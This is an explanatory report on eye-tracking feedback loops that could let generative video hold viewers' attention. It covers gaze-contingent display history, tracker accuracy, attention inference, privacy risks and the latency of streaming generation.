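# Eye-tracking feedback loops in generated media and their risks to users

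## What a gaze-driven content loop is and where the idea came from

A gaze-driven content loop measures where a viewer looks, uses this to estimate whether the viewer is paying attention, changes the text, images or video on the screen, and then measures again. The worry is that someone will use such a loop to keep people watching, with a generative model (software that produces new text, images or video on request) supplying whatever holds their attention. Engineers have built every part of the loop, and researchers have combined several parts in a few small studies. As of December 2026, no known mass-market product runs the whole loop to hold attention. Much of the concern, including the argument that such media could act as a kind of "digital heroin", is therefore about what companies could assemble from existing parts.

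### Two turns of the loop

When a person looks at a page or a picture, the eye stops to take in detail, then jumps to another point. A stop is called a fixation and normally lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds in reading, though *Reading with Screen Magnification* gives a range from under 100 to 500 for a single reader. A jump is called a saccade and takes 20 to 40 milliseconds, during which the viewer sees almost nothing. Both terms are less precise than they seem. An eye tracker records a stream of coordinates, which researchers need an algorithm to sort into fixations and saccades, and the thresholds may depend on details such as text size, as *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, a survey of 124 researchers, points out. Dwell time is how long a person looks at, or stays on, a piece of content.

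In this example, which is invented along with its numbers, a man watches a generated cookery programme on a tablet whose front camera measures where he looks. For a minute his eyes fixate on the cook's hands. Then his gaze scatters toward the edge of the screen and leaves it altogether for most of a second. The software uses the last few seconds of measurements to estimate a score between 0 and 1, which drops from 0.9 to 0.5. When the score is below 0.6, the software changes the video by sending the generator a new instruction, and in the next stretch the cook drops a pan with a crash. The man looks up, his gaze settles on the pan, and the score calculated from the new measurements rises to 0.8.

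The software now has a record that a mishap brought this man's attention back, and it uses that record in the next turn of the loop. A little later he looks away from the cook again, this time at a dog asleep in the corner of the on-screen kitchen. The software lowers its score for the cooking and instructs the generator to wake the dog and walk it to the middle of the picture. The man watches the dog continuously for twenty seconds. By the end of the evening he may have watched a programme about a dog, although he asked for one about risotto and never pressed a button to change it.

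A viewer may look at a generated picture of a dog for a long time because he likes dogs, or because the generator drew it with five legs. Dwell time, the length of time he looks, can't distinguish the two. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for interest, which nobody can measure directly. Engagement has a similar weakness. It means measured use, such as watch time, clicks or return visits, and a company can raise it without leaving anyone better off or more satisfied. If the software learns from experience, its designers must also choose a reward, the number the system is trained to maximize. If they choose dwell time, the system will count the five-legged dog as a success because the viewer looked at it for a long time.

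A gaze-driven content loop can use a fixed rule, such as "below 0.6, make a noise", instead of learning. The early systems that came closest to such a loop mostly used rules like this.

### Pointing, saving computation and holding the eye

The same camera and the same stream of coordinates can serve quite different purposes, which makes them easy to confuse.

The oldest practical use of gaze input is pointing, which lets a person who cannot use a mouse press a button on the screen by looking at it. *Eye Movements and Human Computer Interaction* (2019), an introductory chapter, distinguishes this explicit control from the use of gaze in the background as an additional source of information. Someone who points with their eyes means to give a command and can usually see whether it worked.

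Software can also use gaze to save computation. People see sharply only in a small area around the point they are looking at, so software can draw fine detail there and less elsewhere. *Pegas* (Kam, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a diffusion video generator, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. The system runs the last two of four steps, which refine detail, mainly near the gaze, and afterwards sharpens only 22% of the picture. Over 158 test prompts, it ran up to 1.85 times as fast as the unmodified generator, and average peak memory fell from 32.8 to 21.7 gigabytes. These tests used simulated eye movements; real viewers in a separate study kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. The system does not steer the viewer's gaze. It uses gaze only to set the level of detail in each part of the scene, whose contents are determined by the written prompt.

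This report is about a different use of eye tracking, which is choosing content that keeps the viewer's eye in place or brings it back. The viewer gives no command and may not know that the system is measuring anything. A headset that tracks the eyes to save computation already produces the samples that an attention-holding loop would need. But an eye tracker in a device, even one connected to a video generator, is not by itself evidence that anyone is trying to hold the user's attention.

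### From reading research to Smart Pause

The idea of a screen that responds to the viewer's gaze predates most of the equipment needed to build one. In 1965 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland proposed an experiment that would "make the display presentation depend on where we look", according to a passage quoted on an NC State University design project page.

By the 1970s, psychologists studying reading had built gaze-contingent displays, meaning any displays that change according to where the viewer is looking. In one design, the text is legible only inside a small window that moves with the eye, and rows of x's fill the rest of the line. By changing the text around the point where the eye fixated, experimenters could work out how much a reader takes in during one fixation. Skilled readers picked up the lengths of words at least 12 to 15 characters to the right of the fixation point,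 but the shapes of letters and words no further than 10 characters away. The experimenters were using the displays to study readers, not to keep them reading.

Richard Bolt, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used gaze to control films. *Gaze-Orchestrated Dynamic Windows* (Bolt, 1981) describes a screen thirteen feet across the diagonal with about twenty small films playing at once. When the viewer looked at one, it froze briefly to show that the system had registered the look, and its soundtrack rose above the others. In one version, a long enough stare enlarged the film to fill the screen. Bolt intended the system to help an overloaded executive cope with a large number of events.

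In 1990 Starker and Bolt followed with what they called a gaze-responsive self-disclosing display. It showed a virtual planet with everyday items on it, such as a staircase. *Gaze-Based Infotainment Agents* (Prendinger, Eichner and colleagues, 2007) describes a simple animated face that commented on an item if the viewer's gaze implied interest in it. The display had all four steps of the loop: gaze, an estimate of interest, a change in what the viewer hears, and more gaze.

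The notion of regulating attention, roughly as a thermostat regulates heat, came from aviation. People who only monitor an automated system tend to lose track of the situation and respond badly when something goes wrong. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, tried to counter this with the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Of the measures they compared, the one that reflected engagement best was a ratio of power in three frequency bands:

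engagement index = beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta, the fastest of the three, tends to rise with arousal, while theta tends to rise with inattention. Under what Pope and colleagues called negative feedback, the person took over a tracking task when the index fell, and the computer took it back when the index rose. Under positive feedback, they reversed the rule. They judged each candidate index by whether the loop was stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback, as control theory predicts.

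Only six people took part in that experiment. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated it with 36 people, updating the index every two seconds, and again found that the ratio gave the clearest difference between the two settings. Average tracking error was 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under positive feedback. The gain was small, and technical problems left performance data for only 18 participants, but it suggests that the loop also affected how well people did the task.

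If a video replaced the tracking task and falling attention triggered a livelier picture, the result would look a lot like the cookery programme. But the rule that Pope and colleagues used worked in both directions, so the demand on the person eased as engagement rose. A loop with watch time as its reward has no rule for reducing that demand.

The first video systems that responded to lost attention paused and let the viewer look away. In *EyePliances and EyeReason*, Shell, Vertegaal and colleagues built a television that paused when nobody was watching. The same laboratory, at Queen's University in Ontario, put the idea on a phone. In *eyeLook*, Dickie, Vertegaal and colleagues (2005) fitted a Sony Ericsson handset with a camera and flashing infrared lights that made pupils easy to find from up to a metre away. In their example, a film stops when a commuter glances up to order coffee and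 resumes at the same frame when he looks back. They wanted the phone to stop competing for attention with the people and places around its user.

Samsung brought the same behaviour to the mass market in 2013 with Smart Pause on the Galaxy S4. Samsung said the phone paused a video when the user looked away and resumed it when the user looked back. Ubergizmo's *LookAway Player Brings Samsung's Smart Pause to the iPhone* (2013) reported that the feature used facial recognition rather than the eye tracking people had expected. For the later Galaxy S5, Samsung advised users to hold the phone steady and upright in good light. The best-known consumer product in this history therefore detected only whether the user was paying attention, and its only response was to pause the video.

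Prendinger and colleagues had already gone the other way. In their system two animated presenters advertise rival MP3 players to a seated viewer. About fifty times a second the software works out, for each object on the screen, the share *p* of the last second that the gaze spent on it, and adjusts this to

score = p × (1 + α × (1 − p))

where α allows for how often the gaze enters and leaves the object and for the object's size. If *p* is 0.5 and α is 0.4, the score is 0.6; if the viewer looked at nothing else, *p* is 1 and the adjustment vanishes. Once the score passes a threshold, the object counts as having the viewer's interest. The software also checks whether the viewer's eyes follow when a presenter points at something. If they do not, the other presenter may ask the viewer to pay attention. Or the pair may break off, talk about whatever caught the viewer's eye, and then try to steer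 back to the product. These are the crashing pan and the waking dog, more or less, in a sales pitch from 2007. Prendinger and colleagues had not yet tested whether any of it worked better than a presentation without gaze.

### What generation adds

These media systems chose from material prepared beforehand. Bolt's wall drew on 72.5 minutes of clips spread over three videodiscs. *Gaze-guided viewing of interactive movies* (Vesterby, Voss and colleagues, 2005) describes a two-minute film whose plot branched according to how much attention the viewer paid to its key subjects. Eleven people watched it, and the outcome was much the same for all of them, perhaps because such a short film cannot branch very far. It also made no difference whether viewers knew that their gaze steered the plot. Eleven people provide only thin evidence for this, but the study does show that gaze can steer a film without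 the viewer's knowledge.

A generator can make a clip for one person at one moment, so the system no longer needs a stock of existing footage. How much this adds is debatable. A video platform with an enormous library probably already has something close to right for almost everyone, so generated clips may suit each viewer only modestly better. The gain in timing looks more solid. A feed swaps one finished clip for another, while a generator can alter a clip as it plays, before the viewer has decided to leave. Makers of children's television once ran a slow version of this loop by hand. Their distractor test recorded when a child's eyes left the programme for a rival slide show, but they had to re-edit the programme and test it again, and every child got the same cut.

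Measuring gaze is the easy part, since headsets with eye tracking are already on sale. Streaming generation, which produces video in short chunks while the viewer watches earlier ones, also exists, but it is demanding on hardware. Kam and colleagues report that their fastest version makes about eight frames a second at roughly 1,000 lines on one data-centre graphics card, half the sixteen frames a second their playback needs. *Foveated Diffusion* (2026), a related method for drawing detail only where the eye rests, leaves the link to a live eye tracker and a streaming generator for future work.

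In *Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema*, Bellemare-Pepin, Thölke and colleagues (2026) built a feedback loop between a viewer and an image generator, using EEG instead of gaze. The system measures the complexity of the EEG signal over the last two seconds, then uses it to choose between two prompts and to set how strongly an image model repaints each frame of an existing film. The plot, dialogue and scene order don't change, and the team did not test whether viewers became more engaged. For text, *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a chatbot that would use eye tracking and EEG to classify the reader's state in five-second windows and, when attention drops, highlight words to regain it.

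## How gaze is measured and what it reveals about attention

Any estimate of where a viewer is looking is somewhat wrong. Engineers usually state the error as an angle at the eye, because the same angle produces a bigger miss on a more distant screen:

miss on the screen = viewing distance × tan(angular error)

An error of one degree is about 1.05 cm on a laptop 60 cm away and 0.52 cm on a phone held at 30 cm. What a feedback loop can do with an eye tracker depends largely on the size of this error relative to the items on the screen.

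### Infrared light and the cornea

In the standard laboratory method, which headset makers have adapted, a small lamp shines invisible near-infrared light at the eye. The cornea, the clear curved surface at the front of the eye, reflects the light as a bright point called a glint, and a camera records the glint and the pupil together. When the eye turns, the pupil moves further across the image than the glint does, so the offset between them changes with the direction of gaze. Small head movements shift both by similar amounts, so they have little effect on the offset.

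Converting the offset into a direction takes calibration, because eyes differ in shape and the line of sight does not run exactly through the middle of the pupil. The viewer looks at a few points in known positions, and the software fits a formula to the readings. Chernysh, Shahriar and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation*, used a simple formula of this kind to correct headset readings afterwards:

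h′ = a₁h + b₁v + c₁
v′ = a₂h + b₂v + c₂

Here h and v are the measured horizontal and vertical angles, and h′ and v′ are the corrected ones. The software chooses the six constants that minimize the squared error over the known points. The two c terms remove a constant shift, and the other four correct stretching and tilt.

Chernysh and colleagues had 30 students wear three headsets in turn, with a chin rest and a fresh calibration for each. The typical student's average error was 1.04° on the Meta Quest Pro, 1.50° on the HTC Vive Pro Eye and 2.41° on the HTC Vive Focus Vision, at nominal rates of 90 to 120 readings a second. None of these is the newest headset, and accuracy also depends on software. On hardware equivalent to the Quest Pro, a newer version of Meta's software cut the error from 1.07° to 0.79°.

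Average figures leave out some failures. The Quest Pro's readings stopped for up to 6.04 seconds at a time. When the students closed their eyes as instructed, the headset still marked every reading as valid while the reported gaze drifted by 9.74°. A feedback loop that relied on those readings could record a dozing viewer as paying close attention. The Vive Pro Eye's error rose by 0.70° in a later test with a darker background, though the delay may also have contributed.

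Infrared trackers mounted below a monitor perform about as well as the better headsets if the viewer stays close. In *Fusing Complementary Multi-view Features for Screen-Based Eye Tracking* (2026), a Tobii tracker was off by 1.38 cm (roughly 1.3°) at a viewing distance of 60 cm and by 3.42 cm (roughly 2.0°) at a metre. Tracking is harder with glasses because the system must work out where the screen is as well as where the eye points. *SurgGaze* (2026) reports average errors of 310 pixels for one wearable tracker and 583 for another when people followed the tip of a surgical instrument on a screen. The larger error would span nearly a third of a display 1,920 pixels wide.

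### Ordinary cameras

A phone or laptop camera has no infrared lamp, so the software has to learn from examples how the appearance of the eyes relates to a point on the screen. Researchers train a neural network on photographs of people looking at known points. The software then finds the user's face in the frame, crops out the eyes and passes the crops to the network, often with the whole face so that the network can allow for the angle of the head. The network outputs a gaze direction or a position on the screen. Calibration adapts it to one person by correcting the output or retraining part of the network.

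Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested Chiasm, a tracker made by their own company, on 505 people using their own computers. Calibration used nine points, and the software ran at up to 30 frames a second. Straight after calibration, the average error was 2.39 cm, or 2.28° at a viewing distance of 60 cm, when people looked at pulsing discs designed to attract the eye. The error was 3.18 cm with plain static discs, and 3.77 cm, or about 3.6°, after three minutes of a shooting game that encouraged head movement. Results were worse throughout for people wearing glasses.

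Other webcam trackers are less accurate. WebGazer, the most widely used free one, was off by 4.51 cm in the same comparison. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), a review, puts typical webcam errors at 3° to 4.5°. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, found a median error of 3.72° among 2,993 American adults who looked at news photographs at home, compared with 0.76° in laboratory recordings. She measured error against where everyone else looked on the same photograph, so some of it reflects real differences between people. Chen and Brat (2026), in *Measuring Browser Webcam Gaze Honestly*, recorded higher mean errors of 6.5° to 11°, though with a single user in a single session.

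Gaze is harder to measure on phones because people move them. Zhao, Zeng and Shan (2025), in *Pose-Robust Calibration Strategy for Point-of-Gaze Estimation on Mobile Phones*, photographed 32 students holding a phone in twelve ways and used five of the students to test calibration. Without calibration, their better network had an error of 2.54 cm. Calibrating with nine points reduced the error to 1.42 cm if the student kept the same position, but in any other position it was 2.45 cm, almost as large as without calibration. Calibrating with one point in each of three or four positions worked better than using nine or thirteen points in a single position.

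| Device | Average error | Miss on the screen | Readings per second | Calibration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest Pro | 1.04° | n/a | 90 | Built-in routine | Chernysh and colleagues |
| Vive Pro Eye | 1.50° | n/a | 120 | Built-in routine | Chernysh and colleagues |
| Vive Focus Vision | 2.41° | n/a | 120 | Built-in routine | Chernysh and colleagues |
| Computer webcam, just calibrated | 2.3° at 60 cm | 2.39 cm | 30 | 9 points | Belopolsky and Perdreau |
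| Same, after a three-minute game | 3.6° at 60 cm | 3.77 cm | 30 | 9 points | Belopolsky and Perdreau |
| Phone camera | 4.8° at 30 cm | 2.54 cm | 30 | None | Zhao and colleagues |
| Phone camera, same position | 2.7° at 30 cm | 1.42 cm | 30 | 9 points | Zhao and colleagues |
| Phone camera, new position | 4.7° at 30 cm | 2.45 cm | 30 | 9 points | Zhao and colleagues |

An eye tracker can be calibrated during ordinary use. WebGazer can learn from mouse clicks by assuming that people look at what they click. Chen and Brat calibrated their trackers with a moving target that the user followed by eye. In principle, a generated video could include such a target, such as a bird crossing the frame, and calibrate the tracker without the viewer noticing.

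### What a four-degree error allows

A reasonable working estimate of gaze error for an ordinary camera in everyday use is four degrees, or about 4.2 cm on a screen 60 cm away and 2.1 cm on one 30 cm away.

A laptop screen is about 30 cm wide, so software with an error of 4.2 cm can usually detect whether someone is looking at the screen, with mistakes mainly near the edges. It can also distinguish the left side of a scene from the right. In the cookery programme, it would detect that the man was looking toward the corner where the dog lay. It could not identify which word he was reading, because lines of text on a laptop are perhaps half a centimetre apart, so the estimate could be eight lines away.

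Taking more readings does not fix this error, because averaging reduces only the scatter between readings. In Belopolsky and Perdreau's data, readings for a single point scattered by about 1.05 cm around their own centre, less than half the average miss. Most of the error was therefore an offset that stayed constant while the person looked at that point.

Chen and Brat showed that webcam eye tracking can fail badly on a task that needs fine detail. They used gaze data from a laptop camera in a published method that trains software to outline growths in medical images based on where people looked. In the typical image, 17% of the webcam fixations fell inside the growth, compared with 90% for experts on a laboratory tracker. Software trained on the expert gaze scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 is a perfect outline, while software trained on the webcam gaze scored about zero. The webcam user was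 not a medical expert, which may explain part of the difference.

Webcam tracking works much better for large targets. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* reports correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 between gaze paths from webcams and from laboratory trackers, and supports using webcams to measure sustained looks and gaze on larger areas. Unlike a researcher studying reading, a video generator also controls the layout, so it can place two objects further apart if the tracker cannot separate them.

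Speed limits the measurement less than accuracy does. At 30 frames a second, a camera takes six or seven readings during a typical fixation, which is enough to detect a pause, but a saccade may fall entirely between two frames. Chen and Brat measured a median delay of 22 to 34 milliseconds between a camera frame and the gaze estimate, which hardly matters for a system that responds over several seconds.

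### Devices on sale and signals that need no eye tracker

Dedicated eye tracking is easiest to buy in a headset. Valve's Steam Frame went on sale on 14 September 2026 at $1,059, according to the buyer's guide *Steam Frame vs Quest 3*. iFixit's *Steam Frame* lists two inward-facing cameras, which track the eyes so that the headset can receive the sharpest picture where the wearer is looking. Samsung's Galaxy XR also has eye tracking, and *Upcoming VR Headsets 2026* lists it at $1,799.99. Samsung warns in *Meet Galaxy XR* that glasses and prescription contact lenses may make the tracking less precise. Virtual Reality News rates the eye tracking in Apple's Vision Pro among the best. Tom's Guide's *Valve Steam Frame vs Meta Quest 3* notes that Meta's $599 Quest 3 has no eye-tracking cameras.

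Smart glasses are further behind. DIGITIMES's *AI glasses partners drive growth* (2026) found in August that only a few makers of AI glasses had adopted eye tracking, although DIGITIMES expects the technology to become important for pointing by gaze. Phones and tablets mostly use the ordinary front camera to track gaze. Apple has offered eye control on iPhones and iPads since 2024 as an accessibility setting. The platform's rules partly determine whether an app can read gaze from any of these devices.

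A loop can also use the direction of the head instead of the eyes. Head direction is easier to detect and is often enough to show whether someone has turned away. It is a poor guide to where on a phone they are looking, because a screen 7 cm wide spans only about 13° at 30 cm, and the eyes can cover that without the head moving.

Apps can measure scrolling pauses and watch time without a camera. According to figures Sirotkina cites, people look at a social media post for 2.5 seconds if they are using a desktop computer and only 1.7 if they are using a phone, so even a short pause in scrolling may be informative. An app can log that pause exactly, without calibration, for every user, but it cannot distinguish a viewer who is absorbed from one who has put the phone down to answer the door. Eye tracking can make that distinction and show which part of the picture holds the viewer's interest.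 It may also detect the viewer's gaze wandering before they scroll. Gaze data therefore adds real information, though a company that already holds years of watch-time data might find the gain modest.

### From eye movements to an attention score

Even when the gaze readings are good enough, the software still has to infer attention from them. It first groups the readings into fixations. Sirotkina's rule counted a fixation whenever successive webcam estimates stayed within 3% of the picture for at least 80 milliseconds. The software then summarizes the last few seconds: how much of the time the viewer looked at the screen, how long the fixations lasted, how far the eye jumped, how often the viewer blinked and how wide the pupils were. A classifier trained on people whose state researchers knew or asked about converts this summary into a score.

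The grouping rule can change the result. When Sirotkina timed each webcam fixation from its start to the start of the next, viewers aged 55 and over spent 5.8% longer per fixation than those aged 18 to 34. When she timed the same viewers' fixations from first reading to last, the difference reversed to 1.7%.

Each measure is also ambiguous. A long fixation can mean concentration or a blank stare. Frequent or long blinks may be due to tiredness or dry air. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, found that people trying to spot fakes had wider pupils when watching generated clips than when watching real ones. They had not matched the brightness of the clips, so they could not rule out light as the cause. The problem is worse in a content loop, because the software keeps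 changing the picture and therefore the light. If a crashing pan comes with a bright flash, the viewer's pupils will shrink regardless of how interesting the pan is to them.

Mind wandering is the hardest lapse of attention to detect from gaze because the eyes may stay on the task while thoughts drift. To study it, researchers interrupt people at intervals, ask whether their thoughts had drifted, and train a classifier on the eye movements just before each answer. *From Gaze to Data* (Abdrabou, Ozdel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the privacy risks of combining eye tracking with generative AI, cites work that detects mind wandering in students. The accuracy of such a detector is hard to interpret without knowing how often people drift. If students report drifting at 30% of the interruptions, a program that always answers "attentive" is right 70% of the time but never detects mind wandering.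 The answers used for training are also imperfect, because people do not always notice that their minds have wandered. A feedback loop can therefore detect that a viewer has looked away much more reliably than it can detect that a viewer with a steady gaze has stopped taking anything in.

### Looking without liking

Threat, confusion and clutter all keep people looking. People keep looking at a snarling dog, reread a sentence that makes no sense, and take longer to search a cluttered picture than a plain one. A loop that rewards dwell time therefore rewards generating more of all three.

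Fixation time also varies for reasons unrelated to the content. In museum recordings that Sirotkina analysed, visitors aged 75 and over held each fixation about 23% longer than visitors aged 19 to 34 looking at the same scenes. Software that compared raw fixation times across people could misclassify an older viewer's slower pace as greater interest.

Flaws in generated video, such as a five-legged dog, can draw the eye. In one clip that Shi and colleagues showed, a burning stick pops a balloon while another stick turns into two. People who were simply watching looked mostly at the balloon, while those trying to spot fakes looked more at the stick. When the 40 participants watched normally, their gaze hardly differed between real and generated clips. Subtle flaws may therefore hold the eye mainly when the viewer suspects them, though this may not apply to flaws as glaring as an extra leg.

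The same group then studied whether gaze could reveal how realistic viewers found a video. In Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, 50 people watched five-second clips twice each, judged whether each was real, and rated the realism of the ones they thought were generated. If someone judged a generated clip to be real, the researchers gave it that person's top score. They then trained a model, GazeEval, to predict whether a clip's average rating was above the middle of the scale, using 300 generated clips with about eight viewers each.

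GazeEval was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that used measurements of the video itself and 55% for always guessing the more common answer. So the gaze data contained information missing from those video measurements.

GazeEval's most useful evidence was how closely a person's gaze on a second viewing matched their gaze on the first, which a live content loop cannot compute for someone who sees a video once. A version that compared gaze from only the first viewing with a prediction of where people would look reached 61.7% accuracy. The simplest measures, such as the number and length of fixations, reached 50.3%, below the 55% from guessing. The full model's accuracy fell to 56% with one viewer per clip instead of eight.

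Those results suggest that a few seconds of gaze would be a poor guide to one person's opinion of a video. Pooling data from many viewers is more promising, and a large platform would have them. But GazeEval's viewers knew that some clips were fake and were looking for signs of it, and a realistic video isn't necessarily an enjoyable one. In an earlier experiment with the same two-watch design, people's fixations on first viewing were slightly longer for generated clips than for real ones (362 milliseconds against 341), so a reward based on fixation length would have favoured the generated clips.

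### What else gaze discloses

Gaze records can reveal information about viewers that has little to do with the video on the screen. Abdrabou and colleagues collect studies that have used eye movements to infer identity, age, gender, cultural background, personality, preferences, expertise, passwords and signs of neurological disease. The strength of these inferences varies greatly, as does the equipment used to make them.

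Identity is among the better-supported inferences from gaze. According to Abdrabou and colleagues, patterns of fixations and saccades can distinguish people with high accuracy, even while they passively look at pictures, and can link the same person across separate datasets. This adds little on a personal phone, where the owner is usually logged in, but on a shared television or headset it could show which member of the household is watching. Removing names from a gaze dataset also may not make it anonymous, because the gaze patterns themselves can identify people.

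How well gaze predicts age depends heavily on the tracker. Sirotkina trained a classifier on how long people looked at things and scored it by the chance that it would rank a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. With museum trackers, it separated visitors aged 55 and over from young adults with a score of 0.85, while a classifier that used only where they looked scored 0.65. A single viewer's gaze was much less informative on webcams, where Sirotkina had to average the predictions for ten viewers from the same group to reach 0.86 for age and 0.67 for race. The score for political party was 0.47, no better than guessing. The webcam results are therefore good evidence that gaze can reveal traits of some audiences, but only weak evidence that it can do so for one person at home with a laptop.

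Finding a link between eye movements and a disorder by comparing patients with healthy people does not show that software can pick out patients from the general public. Suppose a condition affects 1% of viewers, and a gaze test correctly classifies 80% of people with the condition and 80% of those without it. Among 10,000 viewers, it would correctly flag 80 of the 100 who have the condition and wrongly flag 1,980 who do not. Fewer than one in 25 flagged viewers would have the condition. An advertiser might still find the list useful, and the people wrongly included would have no way of knowing they were on it.

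Abdrabou and colleagues point out that video-based eye trackers record the face as well as the eyes, that cameras on glasses can capture bystanders, and that someone who once agreed to tracking may forget that it is still running. A viewer's age is probably easier to guess from a photograph of their face than from the length of their fixations.

Preferences may be the easiest thing for a content loop to learn, because the software can arrange its own tests. It could generate a scene with a beach on the left and a mountain on the right, record which side the viewer looks at longer, and swap the sides the next time to rule out a habit of looking left. On a laptop screen, the software could still tell the two sides apart with a tracking error of four degrees. One long look might have many causes, but looking longer at the mountain twenty times out of twenty-five is evidence of a preference,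 which the system can collect without asking the viewer.

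## How generated media can change while it is being watched

A test like the one with the beach and the mountain needs a generator that can change a scene while someone is watching it. Most video generators can't do this. They start with noise and clean up all the frames of a clip together, over tens of steps, so all the frames are finished at the same time. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long several of them took on one Nvidia B200, a high-end data-centre card. The smaller version of Wan 2.1, an open model that many later systems build on, took 30 seconds to generate a clip, and HunyuanVideo 1.5 took nearly 26 minutes. A viewer's eye movements during that wait could influence only a later clip.

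### Chunks, steps and memory

Streaming generation avoids the wait by making the video in short chunks. Engineers usually train a second model to imitate a slow one that generates whole clips. The second model produces each chunk from the chunks before it, in two to four steps instead of about fifty. At each step the model estimates the clean video, and the software mixes some noise back in before the next step. The early steps set layout and movement and the later ones fill in detail, according to Kam and colleagues. To make the cook drop a pan, the software therefore has to send the instruction before the first step, but it can adjust the pan's sharpness later.

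Pegas keeps the cook's appearance consistent by storing earlier frames in memory. Kam and colleagues built it on a streaming system called Ultra Flash, which generates video in chunks of three compressed frames. Each compressed frame expands into four ordinary ones, so a chunk contains 12 ordinary frames, or 0.75 seconds of video at 16 frames a second. The model makes each chunk in four denoising steps, stores it in a fifth pass, and uses the stored chunks to make new ones. The memory holds 21 compressed frames, about five seconds of video, and drops the oldest when it is full.

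If a cook leaves the picture for ten seconds, the generator's five-second memory no longer holds his face, and it may show a different man when he returns unless the written instruction describes him closely. Colours also washed out in streams longer than five seconds, until Kam and colleagues renumbered the stored frames to stay within the range used in the model's training.

In Pegas, gaze also affects what the memory contains. To save memory, Pegas stores a quarter as much as Ultra Flash, favouring regions near the viewer's recent gaze and thinning out or dropping much of the rest. Kam and colleagues acknowledge that this can alter the content of later frames. The finished clips matched their prompts about as well as before, so the effect is probably small. Still, a viewer's gaze can change what a stream shows next, even though nobody designed it to.

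### What the software can change

Between chunks, the software can send the model a new instruction, and recent models accept quite detailed ones. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a research preview that produces 720p video at 24 frames a second, with sound and no fixed length. The user first specifies the setting, the characters, and rules such as gravity, all of which should persist. The user then steers the video by moving the camera continuously and by writing short actions, each with a start and end time and addressed to one character or the whole scene. In Runway's examples, a traveller drinks from a canteen and breaks into a run, a campfire flares, and a sunset fades into a starry night. Speech is also written as an action, which includes the line to be spoken.

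Runway's model takes written actions such as "The dog wakes up and walks to the middle of the kitchen." An action can be slow or sudden and can involve anyone in the scene, so both pace and subject can change. In Runway's demonstrations a person supplies the actions, but a program could write them just as well.

Runway Characters turns one picture into a talking figure whose lips, expression, head and eyes move to match a soundtrack. Developers can already build with it, and Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) lists the BBC among the companies doing so. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) presents a model that draws the whole interface of an app or website frame by frame as the user acts on it. In an interface like that, the software could change the controls around a video as easily as the video itself, presumably including the stop button.

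Text is the quickest medium to change. A language model usually writes faster than people read, and a screen can swap in prepared words within a single refresh, which is how the moving-window experiments of the 1970s kept up with readers' eye movements. Someone reading four words a second spends fifteen seconds on a sixty-word paragraph, which gives a program plenty of time to rewrite the next paragraph based on how the reader is responding to the current one.

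Speech is slower to change, because a listener notices at once if a sentence breaks off in the middle. A character's reply also starts after a delay, which Runway's *Research Papers* puts at 1.75 seconds from the end of the user's speech, although the model takes only 37 milliseconds for each frame of the face. Working out the reply and turning it into sound presumably takes up most of the delay.

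### The commit horizon

Kam and colleagues use the term commit horizon for the time from reading the viewer's gaze to the end of the display of the frames chosen on the basis of that reading. It is a simple sum:

commit horizon = lead time + display time

The lead time is the age of the gaze reading when a chunk's first frame appears, and the display time is how long the chunk then plays. The commit horizon is the sum of the two. In Pegas, the generator commits each chunk 0.75 seconds before display and the chunk plays for 0.75 seconds, so the commit horizon is 1.5 seconds. People make three to four saccades (rapid eye movements) a second, so a viewer will have moved their eyes two or three times before the first frame appears and about five times before the last one disappears.

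Sharpening can start later because it adds detail to an existing scene. The system reads the gaze 0.25 seconds before the sharpened frames start playing, and they play for half a second, so the commit horizon is 0.75 seconds.

If the man watching the cookery programme looks away at a random moment and the software reacts instantly, it still waits an average of 0.375 seconds until it next commits to a chunk, which appears 0.75 seconds later. The pan would crash about 1.1 seconds after his eyes moved.

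This schedule assumes that the generator keeps up with playback, but Pegas is too slow to do so. On one L40S, a data-centre card, Ultra Flash needs 222 milliseconds per output frame, or about 4.5 frames a second. The best speed-up, 1.85 times, would raise that to about 8.3, roughly half the 16 frames a second needed for playback.

| System and card | Frames per second | Time to make a 0.75-second chunk |
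|---|---|---|
| Ultra Flash, L40S | 4.5 | 2.7 s |
| Pegas, L40S | 8.3 | 1.4 s |
| Ultra Flash, H100 | 9.6 | 1.2 s |
| Pegas, H100 | 12.4 | 1.0 s |
| Needed for playback | 16 | 0.75 s |

The H100 was the fastest card in the comparison, and even there a minute of viewing would take about 77 seconds to generate.

Pegas uses gaze only to save computation, but its tests are relevant to whether software can predict where a viewer is about to look. The tests used simulated gaze from a model that predicts where people would look in a video, and real gaze may be harder to predict. When the system chose which region to sharpen a quarter of a second ahead, the simulated gaze was inside that region 84% of the time, and half of its departures lasted a quarter of a second or less.

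Kam and colleagues also ran a small test of whether sharpening attracts the eye. Their simulated viewers normally watched the Ultra Flash version of a clip, so their gaze could not respond to anything Pegas did. For 36 prompts, the team had them watch the Pegas output instead, fed the resulting gaze back into Pegas, and repeated the process. In the second round, the gaze was inside the sharpened region on 82.4% of frames when Pegas drew the surroundings at half resolution, compared with 80.4% when it drew the whole frame at full resolution. Kam and colleagues write that this may hint that sharp regions attract gaze, but that one iteration is too little evidence for a claim. Their caution is justified, because the gap is only two percentage points, the test involved no human viewers, and the simulated viewers may favour sharp detail more than people do.

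### Faster than a fixation

A system can have a high frame rate and still respond slowly. Chou and colleagues give the example of a model that makes thirty frames in one batch every second. It runs at thirty frames a second, but the user waits a full second to see the effect of any input. They aimed for a delay of under 50 milliseconds, because people start to notice delays at about 50 to 60 milliseconds.

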